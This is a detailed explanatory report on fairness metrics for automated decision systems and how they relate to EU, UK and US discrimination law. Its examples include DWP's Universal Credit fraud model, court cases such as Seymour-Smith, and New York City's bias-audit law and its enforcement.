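| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats it as a good sign when both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. It reasons that the model should refer a group more often if fraud is more common among that group's requests. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 fail this check, because the model referred them far more often and was right less often. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

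However, the check is too lenient in the case of couples. They pass because both of their figures are below 1, but the model referred them almost as often as single people, and their referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. If 40% of single people's referrals were correct, fewer than 10% of couples' referrals would be. The problem is clearer under Amsterdam's metric, which shows that couples were more likely than single people to be wrongly referred as long as more than about 21% of single people's referrals were correct.

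By the same metric, people aged 55 to 65 were at least 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred as those aged 35 to 44. Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be wrongly referred, even though referrals were about equally reliable for both groups.

A wrong referral does less harm at DWP than in Amsterdam. When staff approved a request that the model had referred, the median delay was one day, compared with none for requests that weren't referred. DWP gives this as a reason to keep using the model. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and the calculation leaves out honest people whom staff refused, counting their referrals as correct.

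DWP treats age as the only legally protected characteristic in its analysis. It asks claimants optional questions about ethnic origin and other characteristics, but it uses the answers only if at least 70% respond, and too few of the people referred did. DWP says its figures on nationality, couple status and reported illness can't stand in for protected characteristics. But the UK's Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality, so the disparity for non-UK nationals concerns a protected group. Amnesty International argued that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Even with so few answers, DWP could have published a range, as He and colleagues suggest.

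DWP's data are better than Amsterdam's in one respect, because the department also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests without telling them which requests the model considered risky. DWP therefore has outcomes for people the model didn't flag, and could estimate true and false positive rates for at least the larger groups. It used the sample to show that the model finds fraud about 2.9 times as effectively as random selection, but its fairness assessment doesn't include error rates for any group.

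In August 2026, the IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model and concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. According to *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had assured the IMA, partly through classified information, that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model. But leaving out nationality doesn't ensure equal results, as Amsterdam found, and DWP's figures show that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. The classified material may contain a good explanation for this difference, but the public can't check it.

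DWP knew applicants' ages and nationalities, so it could have measured the differences in referral rates before launch by running the model on old requests, but it needed staff decisions to learn which referrals were correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is trying out a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, which gives it another chance to test before launch. Unless more claimants answer the equality questions, it will again be unable to compare most protected groups.

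## Does meeting a fairness metric show that discrimination law is met?

Meeting a fairness metric does not show that discrimination law is met. A metric can show that a system puts a group at a disadvantage, but a court also has to decide whom to compare with whom, and whether the organisation had a good enough reason. For example, a model used by the Department for Work and Pensions referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but its referrals were about equally reliable for both groups. A claimant would cite the referral rates and the department would cite the reliability, but a court couldn't decide the case from either figure.

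### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A benefits office that added ten points to every woman's fraud score would be directly discriminating against women. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that the claimant doesn't have to prove intent. The office also can't defend itself by giving a good reason, apart from a few exceptions in the legislation.

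Leaving a protected characteristic out of a model doesn't always prevent direct discrimination, because the EU's Court of Justice treats some proxies as equivalent to the characteristic. In *Dekker* (1990), it ruled that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it found that an extra identity check for customers born outside the EU was not direct ethnic discrimination, because country of birth doesn't always correspond to ethnic origin. These cases don't settle how the Court would treat a model whose many inputs together identify a protected group almost perfectly.

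None of the three main criteria tests for direct discrimination. Suppose a system adds ten points to every woman's score, and women would otherwise score ten points lower than men. The selection rates would then be equal, but the office would investigate a woman whose file would have earned a man a score of 65, too low to trigger an investigation. A name-swap test is better suited to finding this, because it changes only the protected characteristic.

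Indirect discrimination is a neutral rule, such as a threshold of 70 for everyone, that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and cannot be objectively justified. A case involves several steps:

1. The claim must concern a characteristic and an area of life that the law covers. The EU directives protect the most characteristics at work, including age, disability and religion. For social benefits, they cover ethnic origin and, for some benefits, sex, though the Charter or national law may go further.
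2. The claimant must present facts that suggest a particular disadvantage compared with other people.
3. The burden of proof then shifts to the organisation, which must show that it has a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud.
4. The organisation must also show that its rule is proportionate, meaning that it is suited to the aim and that no less discriminatory rule would achieve it.

*Kalliri* (2017) shows how little the question of whether a rule is justified can depend on numbers. Greece required all applicants to its police schools to be at least 1.70 m tall, and the Court of Justice found that this disadvantaged far more women than men. The Court accepted that having an effective police force was a legitimate aim, but doubted that fitness for police work depends on height and suggested that Greece could test applicants' physical ability instead. Data on height could establish the disadvantage,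 but not whether such a test would work as well.

Even good statistics may only shift the burden of proof. In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered a complaint from a student whose exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The institute presumed indirect discrimination based on her experience and research on unequal error rates in face recognition, so the university had to disprove it. In 2023, the institute accepted the university's evidence that the software had not worked worse for her because of her skin colour.

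### How the Court of Justice uses statistics

The Court has never set a numerical threshold for a particular disadvantage. Its case law includes quite different figures:

| Case | Figures | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Danfoss* (1989) | Men's average pay was 6.85% higher than women's | Enough to shift the burden of proof, because employees couldn't see how the employer set pay |
| *Rinner-Kühn* (1989) | 89% of the people affected were women | Enough to presume discrimination |
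| *Nolte* (1995) | About 60% of the people affected were women | Probably not enough, according to the Court's legal adviser |
| *Seymour-Smith* (1999) | 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a requirement | Apparently not enough, unless the gap had lasted a long time |

*Seymour-Smith* concerned a rule that UK workers needed two years with the same employer before they could claim compensation for unfair dismissal. Women met this requirement at 89% of the rate men did, which would also satisfy the "four-fifths" rule of thumb used in US hiring cases. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men failed to meet it, so women were 38% more likely to lack this protection. The same gap can therefore look small or fairly large, depending on whether one compares the rates of meeting the requirement or of failing it.

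When the case returned to the UK, most of the judges in the House of Lords decided that the gap was large enough because it had persisted for years. But they ruled that the government had justified the requirement, so the claimants lost.

In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice said the best approach was to compare the shares of men and women who could and couldn't meet a requirement. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call this the Court's "gold standard" but note that the Court hasn't followed it consistently. The Court has also accepted cases without statistics. In *Schnorbus* (2000), it considered it obvious that giving priority to people who had done compulsory military service disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve.

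The figures also have to cover the people the rule applies to. In a case about a rule that applied throughout Germany, the Court rejected statistics on part-time workers in Berlin. By the same logic, if a benefits office chose its own threshold, figures on its own applicants should carry more weight than the provider's national test results.

Courts may also fail to recognise a disadvantage that a metric shows. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a claimant who could not prove discrimination on age or sexual orientation alone could not prove it on the two combined. A claim by the minority women in the earlier example might fail for the same reason, since their higher rate of wrongful flags appeared only when sex and ethnic origin were combined. An assessor should still report such a gap.

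### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the US

US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment generally requires proof of intent, unlike direct discrimination in the EU. A fairness metric is weak evidence of intent because, as Katyal (2022) notes in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an algorithm can have a disparate impact on a minority without its designer intending it.

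Disparate impact doesn't require intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a case has three steps:

1. The worker or applicant shows that a specific practice, such as a screening score, causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that has less impact and meets the employer's needs, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

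The last step differs from EU law, where the organisation has to show that no less discriminatory rule would do.

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules on race discrimination by organisations it funds.

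The order couldn't change Title VII, so workers can still sue, and some states have their own laws. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 or over to pursue a collective claim that screening software from Workday, a US company, had a disparate impact on them under a separate age discrimination law. A US benefits office faces less risk because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over the disparate impact rules that cover race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Enforcing those rules therefore depends on the agencies, which are now under orders to give such claims low priority.

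### Which legal questions the metrics can inform

| Legal question | Useful measurements | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic? | A name-swap or similar paired test | Whether a proxy is equivalent to the characteristic |
| Is a group at a disadvantage? | Selection rates, or error rates if the court compares people with the same outcome | How large a gap must be, and whom to compare |
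| Is the system suited to its aim? | Calibration, predictive parity, accuracy | Whether the recorded outcomes are right |
| Would a less harmful system do? | The same metrics for an alternative system | Whether the alternative is practical and serves the aim well enough |
| Does the aim outweigh the harm? | None | The whole question |

Demographic parity is closest to the comparison in *Seymour-Smith* because both compare how often a rule affects each group. Equalised odds compares only people with the same recorded outcome. This can make the comparison more relevant, but it relies on the outcome justifying a difference in treatment. Weerts and colleagues point out that using equalised odds to distribute a benefit implies accepting the status quo.

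Calibration is more relevant to the evidence behind decisions than to who bears their burden. If a score of 70 means the same risk in both groups, the office has some support for using the score, but it still has to show that this risk is high enough to justify an investigation.

A metric for one system can't show whether a better system exists. Lower accuracy for group A than for group B, for example, may suggest room for improvement, but the office would need to test another model to find out whether the improvement is achievable. A court would then have to decide whether the office should have borne the cost.

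### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues looked for a statistic that courts could use without treating it as decisive. In some older sex discrimination cases, the Court of Justice asked whether women made up most of the people a rule disadvantaged. This test works poorly for minorities. In a company with 100 white employees and 10 Black ones, a rule that harmed all the Black employees would pass if it also harmed 10 white ones, because Black employees would then be only half of those harmed.

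They instead compare the protected group's share of the people a decision disadvantages with its share of everyone else:

D = protected people among the disadvantaged / everyone disadvantaged

A = protected people among the advantaged / everyone advantaged

There is demographic disparity if D is greater than A. Conditional demographic disparity makes the same comparison among people who share some other attribute r, such as the type of benefit they applied for:

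D<sub>r</sub> > A<sub>r</sub>

Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 claims, with group A as the protected group:

| | Group A investigated | Group A not investigated | Group B investigated | Group B not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing claims | 120 | 180 | 80 | 120 |
| Childcare claims | 10 | 90 | 40 | 360 |
| Total | 130 | 270 | 120 | 480 |

Group A makes up 52% of the people investigated (130 of 250) but 36% of those not investigated (270 of 750), a disparity of 16 percentage points. The disparity disappears when each type of claim is considered separately. Among people with housing claims, group A makes up 60% of those investigated and 60% of those not investigated. For childcare claims, both figures are 20%. Group A is investigated more often overall because most of its claims are for housing, and the office investigates 40% of housing claims but only 10% of childcare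 claims.

Wachter and colleagues average each share across the types of claim, weighted by the number of people in each, to get one figure. They apply this method to 1970s graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the six departments with public data, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. After conditioning on department, these shares were 40% and 42%. The shares changed because women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most people.

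An assessor should report the figures for each department along with the average, because almost all of the two-point difference in women's favour comes from one department with only 108 female applicants, and two other departments showed a slight disparity against women. D − A also depends on the size of each group. If an office investigates 50% of one group and 10% of another, the disparity is about 48 points when both groups have 500 people, but only 8 points when the first has 20 people and the second has 980. The assessor should therefore report selection rates as well.

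The main weakness is that an office could make a gap disappear by conditioning on something that causes the discrimination. The type of claim may fairly explain the gap if housing claims are riskier, but it is a much weaker explanation if the office investigates them more often only because its housing team has spare inspectors. Wachter and colleagues accept that the choice of condition is political, and say their statistic can't determine whether a disparity is illegal or justified. They recommend the statistic as common evidence for both sides, and it works well for that purpose.

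Weerts and colleagues are more doubtful about drawing general rules from the case law, because the Court rarely relies on statistics and its cases differ too much to yield transferable thresholds. They suggest that assessors also consider whether a gap reinforces an existing inequality. In *YS v NK* (2020), for example, the Court's adviser reasoned that cuts to large pensions affected men more because men had earned more, and so didn't worsen economic inequality between the sexes. A conditional statistic could show how much of that gap came from the size of people's pensions, but not why it should matter legally.

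### Metrics that preserve existing inequality

A system can also meet a metric by reproducing past discrimination. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly predicts the recorded outcomes always satisfies it. Equalised odds, calibration and predictive parity are bias preserving, as are 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review. Demographic parity and its conditional version are "bias transforming", because a model that predicts the recorded outcomes perfectly can still fail them.

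Suppose 10% of claims are false in both groups, but inspectors also mistook clumsy form-filling for fraud and recorded 20% of group A's claims as false. Software that reproduced these records perfectly would flag 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. It would satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity on the recorded data, yet half of the people it flagged in group A would be honest. Checking demographic parity would reveal the gap in flag rates, but not the reason for it.

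Wachter and colleagues argue that an organisation takes a legal risk if it uses a bias-preserving metric in an area with a history of established discrimination. They suggest that doing so could itself give a claimant enough evidence to shift the burden of proof. That seems plausible if the organisation knew its records were unreliable, but too strong as a general rule. If the records are accurate, matching them may help show that the system suits its purpose.

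Bias-transforming metrics carry risks too. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing demographic parity in lending could leave more people with debts they can't repay, as in the simulation by Liu and colleagues. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) adds that equalising selection rates doesn't identify whose records were wrong, and could overcorrect if part of the gap is real. The paper recommends finding a better measure of the outcome where possible, which in this example would mean having independent inspectors recheck a sample of group A's cases.

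### Whether complying with the AI Act is enough

A provider could meet the AI Act's requirements on bias and still sell a system whose use breaks discrimination law. Meding argues that metrics for a system's outputs don't apply directly to Article 10, because that article concerns the data going into the system and the Act never defines "bias". Article 15(4) covers biased outputs, but only when a system keeps learning after release and its outputs may influence its later inputs. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to most outputs.

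The Act addresses outputs slightly more than this suggests, given what Annex IV requires providers to document, but it doesn't require providers to achieve a particular result. Even if a future technical standard sets a required result, following it would create a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act, not with the equality directives.

An Article 27 assessment wouldn't settle whether discrimination law is met either. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) expect that, without litigation, market surveillance authorities will judge how deployers balance fundamental rights. A court hearing a discrimination claim would still have to apply the tests above.

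### When correcting a metric may be illegal

An office that finds a gap in false positive rates might close it by setting a different threshold for each group, but people with the same score would then be treated differently. If it investigates people in group A who score above 80 and people in group B who score above 70, someone with a score of 75 would be investigated only if they were in group B. That person could claim direct discrimination, and the office can't justify the different treatment by pointing to a better metric.

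EU law allows some "positive action" to make up for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic, but the Court of Justice has been strict about preferential treatment:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer also considered each man's circumstances and could choose him instead.
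- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that let a university choose a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts et al.) concludes that automatic group thresholds would probably fail these tests if courts treated them as quotas. A narrower version might pass in hiring. An employer could treat candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05 as equally qualified, prefer the underrepresented group among them, and have a person review each case. The employer would have to persuade a court that scores of 0.90 and 0.92, for example, represent equal qualifications, and national law would have to allow that employer to take positive action.

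A group-specific rule may be unlawful even if good statistics support it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exception that had let insurers set prices and benefits by sex where data showed a difference in risk between men and women.

The argument for separate thresholds is that the original scores may not be neutral. In the earlier example, inspectors recorded twice as many false claims in group A as there really were. Perhaps only 40% of people in group A with a score of 80 have made a false claim, compared with 60% of people in group B with a score of 60. With a single threshold of 70, the office would investigate these people in group A but not those in group B, who are more likely to have made a false claim. Separate thresholds could treat people with the same real risk alike, which Weerts and colleagues would see as avoiding discrimination rather than as positive action.

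The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted a similar argument when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute decided that this wouldn't be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. The decision supports the argument, but the institute isn't a court, and Breeze was distributing recommendations rather than a limited number of jobs.

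*Kalliri* also offers some indirect support. The Court noted that Greece had previously set a lower minimum height of 1.65 m for female police applicants, which suggested that requiring 1.70 m of everyone wasn't necessary. But the Court did not decide whether the separate minimums were lawful.

On balance, separate thresholds are hard to defend unless the office has independent evidence that the same score indicates different levels of risk in different groups. A gap in the metric isn't enough, because faulty records or a real difference in risk could cause it. Article 4a of the AI Act doesn't justify separate thresholds either, since it permits processing sensitive data to correct bias, not treating people differently based on that data.

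It is safer to correct the records, change the outcome the model predicts, or adjust the training data, as Amsterdam did, so that the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. Weerts and colleagues think some such measures, like giving a minority more weight in training, shouldn't raise the same concerns, particularly if they improve accuracy for the minority without reducing it for others. These measures can still distort the scores, so the office would have to retest calibration afterwards.

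US employers have less freedom. Since 1991, Title VII has banned them from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic firefighters had scored well. The city needed strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to disparate impact liability, and a gap in pass rates alone wasn't enough.

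### Whether a metric can ever decide a case

He and colleagues argue that metrics help identify risks of discrimination but can't establish whether a system is lawful. A court may find a system discriminatory even though it meets a metric, or may accept a disadvantage because the organisation has justified it.

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is good evidence that equal outcomes overall don't show that discrimination law is met. Connecticut required employees to pass a written test to be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, so Black candidates did better overall. The US Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the test to sue, because the final figures didn't make up for the barrier they had faced. Likewise, a benefits office could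 investigate groups at equal rates overall while one of its rules unfairly excludes a group.

The House of Lords ruling in *Seymour-Smith* supports the view that a disparity between groups is not always unlawful, because the judges accepted that a requirement put women at a disadvantage and still found it lawful.

*Danfoss* is harder to reconcile with the position. A pay gap of less than 7% was enough to require an explanation from the employer, because its employees couldn't see how it set their pay. An organisation in that situation that can't explain its own system will lose, in effect on the statistic alone. This could easily happen to an office that bought a score from a provider and knows only that the score flags one group twice as often as another. A good result also has practical value, because equal selection rates make it harder for a claimant to show a disadvantage.

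## What happened where a law named the metric?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to calculate a fairness metric, the impact ratio, for some hiring software. This gave researchers figures to compare across companies, but few employers published them and the city did little to check. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York State have also described specific tests, which have produced even less public evidence.

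### The calculation New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a "bias audit" as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that includes testing for disparate impact. It doesn't give a formula. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, supplied one in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

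If the software advances 48% of men and 47% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The impact ratio is demographic parity expressed as a ratio.

When a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor doesn't need to know the employer's threshold, but this method can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, women's impact ratio at that threshold is 0.25.

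The auditor has to compare the two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. The comparison does not include age or disability. The auditor can omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the employer must still publish that group's size and selection rate.

The data should come from the tool's actual use. Employers can share an audit based on pooled records if they contribute their own or have never used the tool. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data instead. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, sets no standard for test data and no minimum number of records. It also bans guessing a candidate's sex or ethnicity, so people who don't state theirs are left out of the calculation.

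Local Law 144 requires employers to get a new audit every year and post a summary on their website, but it sets no passing score. The department states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". In one of the rule's examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this figure could keep using the software under Local Law 144, though a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

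### The four-fifths rule

People reading these audits usually compare the ratios with 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. But a smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

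The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission itself has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The rule never bound the courts. Federal agencies have less use for it now that they give disparate impact claims low priority, but it still matters in private lawsuits. New York City wrote the rule's formula into its own regulations, so employers there have to calculate impact ratios whatever the federal agencies do.

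*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) argues that computer scientists turned one part of disparate impact law into a "disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness software. The paper is right that the metric leaves out most of the law, because a ratio of 0.79 or 0.81 doesn't show whether the employer's practice was justified.

The rule is also unreliable for small groups. In another of the department's examples, an employer's software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

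A bigger problem for anyone who borrows the rule outside hiring is that, as in *Seymour-Smith*, the result depends on which outcome they count. Suppose a fraud model flags 2% of group A and 1% of group B:

| What the assessor counts | Group A | Group B | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 2% | 1% | 0.50 |
| People left alone | 98% | 99% | 0.99 |

The model fails the four-fifths rule badly in the first row and passes easily in the second. Any system that leaves more than 80% of every group alone will pass if the assessor counts being left alone as being selected. Local Law 144 mostly avoids this problem because the city defined selection as moving forward in the hiring process. A benefits office that adopted only the 0.8 threshold would have to decide what counts as being selected.

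An odds ratio is less sensitive to the choice between measuring who is flagged and who is not. The odds of being flagged are about 2.02 times as high in group A as in group B, and group A's odds of not being flagged are lower by the same factor.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They searched as if they were applying for jobs and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates about the software. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

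The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law doesn't cover every employer that uses this software. An employer is covered only if it relies solely on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a company that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit. A company that uses the same software but gives the score 30% and an interview 40% doesn't need one. Outsiders can't see these weights, so they can't tell which of the two companies needs an audit.

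Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing audit might mean that the employer doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, is ignoring the law, or has posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Galdón-Clavell describes the result as 5% of "covered employers", but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were covered.

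The sample also came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of, say, warehouse or restaurant staff.

### What the published ratios show

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But employers have reasons to publish bad results less often than good ones, so low ratios may be more common than this sample suggests. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit could cost the employer more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

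Suppose 100 employers commission an audit and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 90% of those with a ratio of 0.8 or higher publish their results and only 10% of the others do, the public will see 45 good audits and 5 bad ones. Only a tenth of the published audits would show a low ratio, even though half of the tools have one.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the software.

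Gerchick and colleagues made a much larger collection, covering 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure isn't directly comparable with nine in 386, which counts ratios, because a full audit includes up to 23 groups. If each of 23 groups had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, and these chances were independent, about 40% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Counting audits instead of ratios therefore explains most of the difference. All the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing women with men overall.

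Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some candidates hadn't given their race or sex, and in several, the people missing far outnumbered those included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone missing belonged to the group in question. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x people are missing, the group's selection rate must be between these limits:

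s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the city's example, a CV-screening tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants have an unknown sex or ethnicity. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the ratio would be 0.51. If all 250 were Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.27, and Black applicants would have the highest selection rate of any group.

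Such extremes are unlikely. Assuming them, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, but the figure fell to 28% when the researchers spread applicants with missing answers across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. Even so, when many answers are missing, an employer's ratio of 0.85 isn't good evidence of equal treatment.

Auditors did not all apply the law's formula in the same way, because they interpreted the comparison group differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to be roughly equal across groups regardless of how the real tool behaves.

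Several employers also posted results that seemed to come from the same pooled analysis, so applicants often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer they were applying to. Because employers set different thresholds, one company's ratio could be much lower than a pooled ratio of 0.95.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and identified one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

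The department relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Complaints would probably have been rare anyway, because a candidate can't tell whether an employer gave a score enough weight to require an audit. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the department also seldom used the technical help available from another city office when deciding which tools the law covered.

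The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the software where appropriate and better handling of complaints. It also has a new commissioner and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, warns companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and advises them to list the automated hiring tools they use. Low compliance before 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how the law would work if it were well enforced.

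### Quantitative tests for insurers

Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bans insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. It is separate from the state's AI act, whose assessment duty legislators repealed in 2026. In September 2023, the state's insurance division published a draft rule with a specific test for life insurers:

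1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address.
2. Compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy.
3. Make the same comparison for the premium per $1,000 of cover.
4. If a difference is statistically significant and reaches 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums, investigate which outside data contribute to it.

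These thresholds trigger further testing, which is more cautious than using a number to declare a product fair or unfair. They can give different results from the four-fifths rule. If an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 85% of Black applicants, the 5-point gap would require more testing, although the impact ratio is 0.94. If the approval rates are 10% and 6%, the 4-point gap would not require more testing, although the ratio is 0.60. Life insurers usually approve most applicants, so the draft would often be stricter than the four-fifths rule.

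Unlike New York City, Colorado handles missing data by estimating everyone's ethnicity. This keeps everyone in the analysis, but wrong estimates usually shrink the measured gap. If the estimates were as accurate as in the earlier surname example, a real gap of 8 points would be measured as 4.8, just below the threshold.

The division had still not adopted the draft in October 2025, so there are no results by which to judge the 5-point test. That month, it extended a different rule, on governance, from life insurers to car and health insurers. The governance rule requires insurers to document their testing for discrimination but doesn't prescribe a calculation.

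New York State's financial regulator took a looser approach in a July 2024 circular letter on how insurers use AI and outside data to accept customers and set prices. The letter is guidance on existing law. The regulator expects insurers to check whether their systems have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. An insurer that finds such an effect should establish whether there is a legitimate explanation, then look for a less discriminatory alternative. These steps are much closer to those in a US disparate impact case than Local Law 144's requirements are.

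The letter encourages insurers to use several metrics, such as the adverse impact ratio, which compares rates of favourable outcomes, and the odds ratio for denials. It doesn't set a threshold for any of them. In the example with approval rates of 90% and 85%, the adverse impact ratio is 0.94 and the odds ratio is about 1.6, so an insurer could describe the same result as a small gap or a fairly large one. The letter also doesn't require insurers to publish their results, so outsiders can't compare companies.

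### What naming a metric gained and missed

The best argument for naming a metric is that it let Gerchick and colleagues compare 116 audits. If each employer had chosen its own metric, one might have reported accuracy and another the share of successful hires, leaving little to compare. A fixed formula is also easier to apply. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that automates much of the work, though they found problems with the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself. Both work for Eticas, the company behind the Barcelona audit.

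Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues partly defend the law. They think its main benefit is making employers pause to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That reduces algorithmic bias but may not reduce discrimination, because the recruiters who replace the software could be more biased. Employers don't have to publish selection rates for a human process, though Amsterdam's comparison of its model with its caseworkers shows how useful those figures would be.

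The city's metric also leaves out what recruiters do with the tool's recommendations, and whether the tool is any good at finding suitable candidates.

Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would give employers a clear target and stop the worst tools from staying in use after an audit. But a strict minimum of 0.8 would penalise some employers for chance results in small groups, and Title VII bans employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex to reach it.

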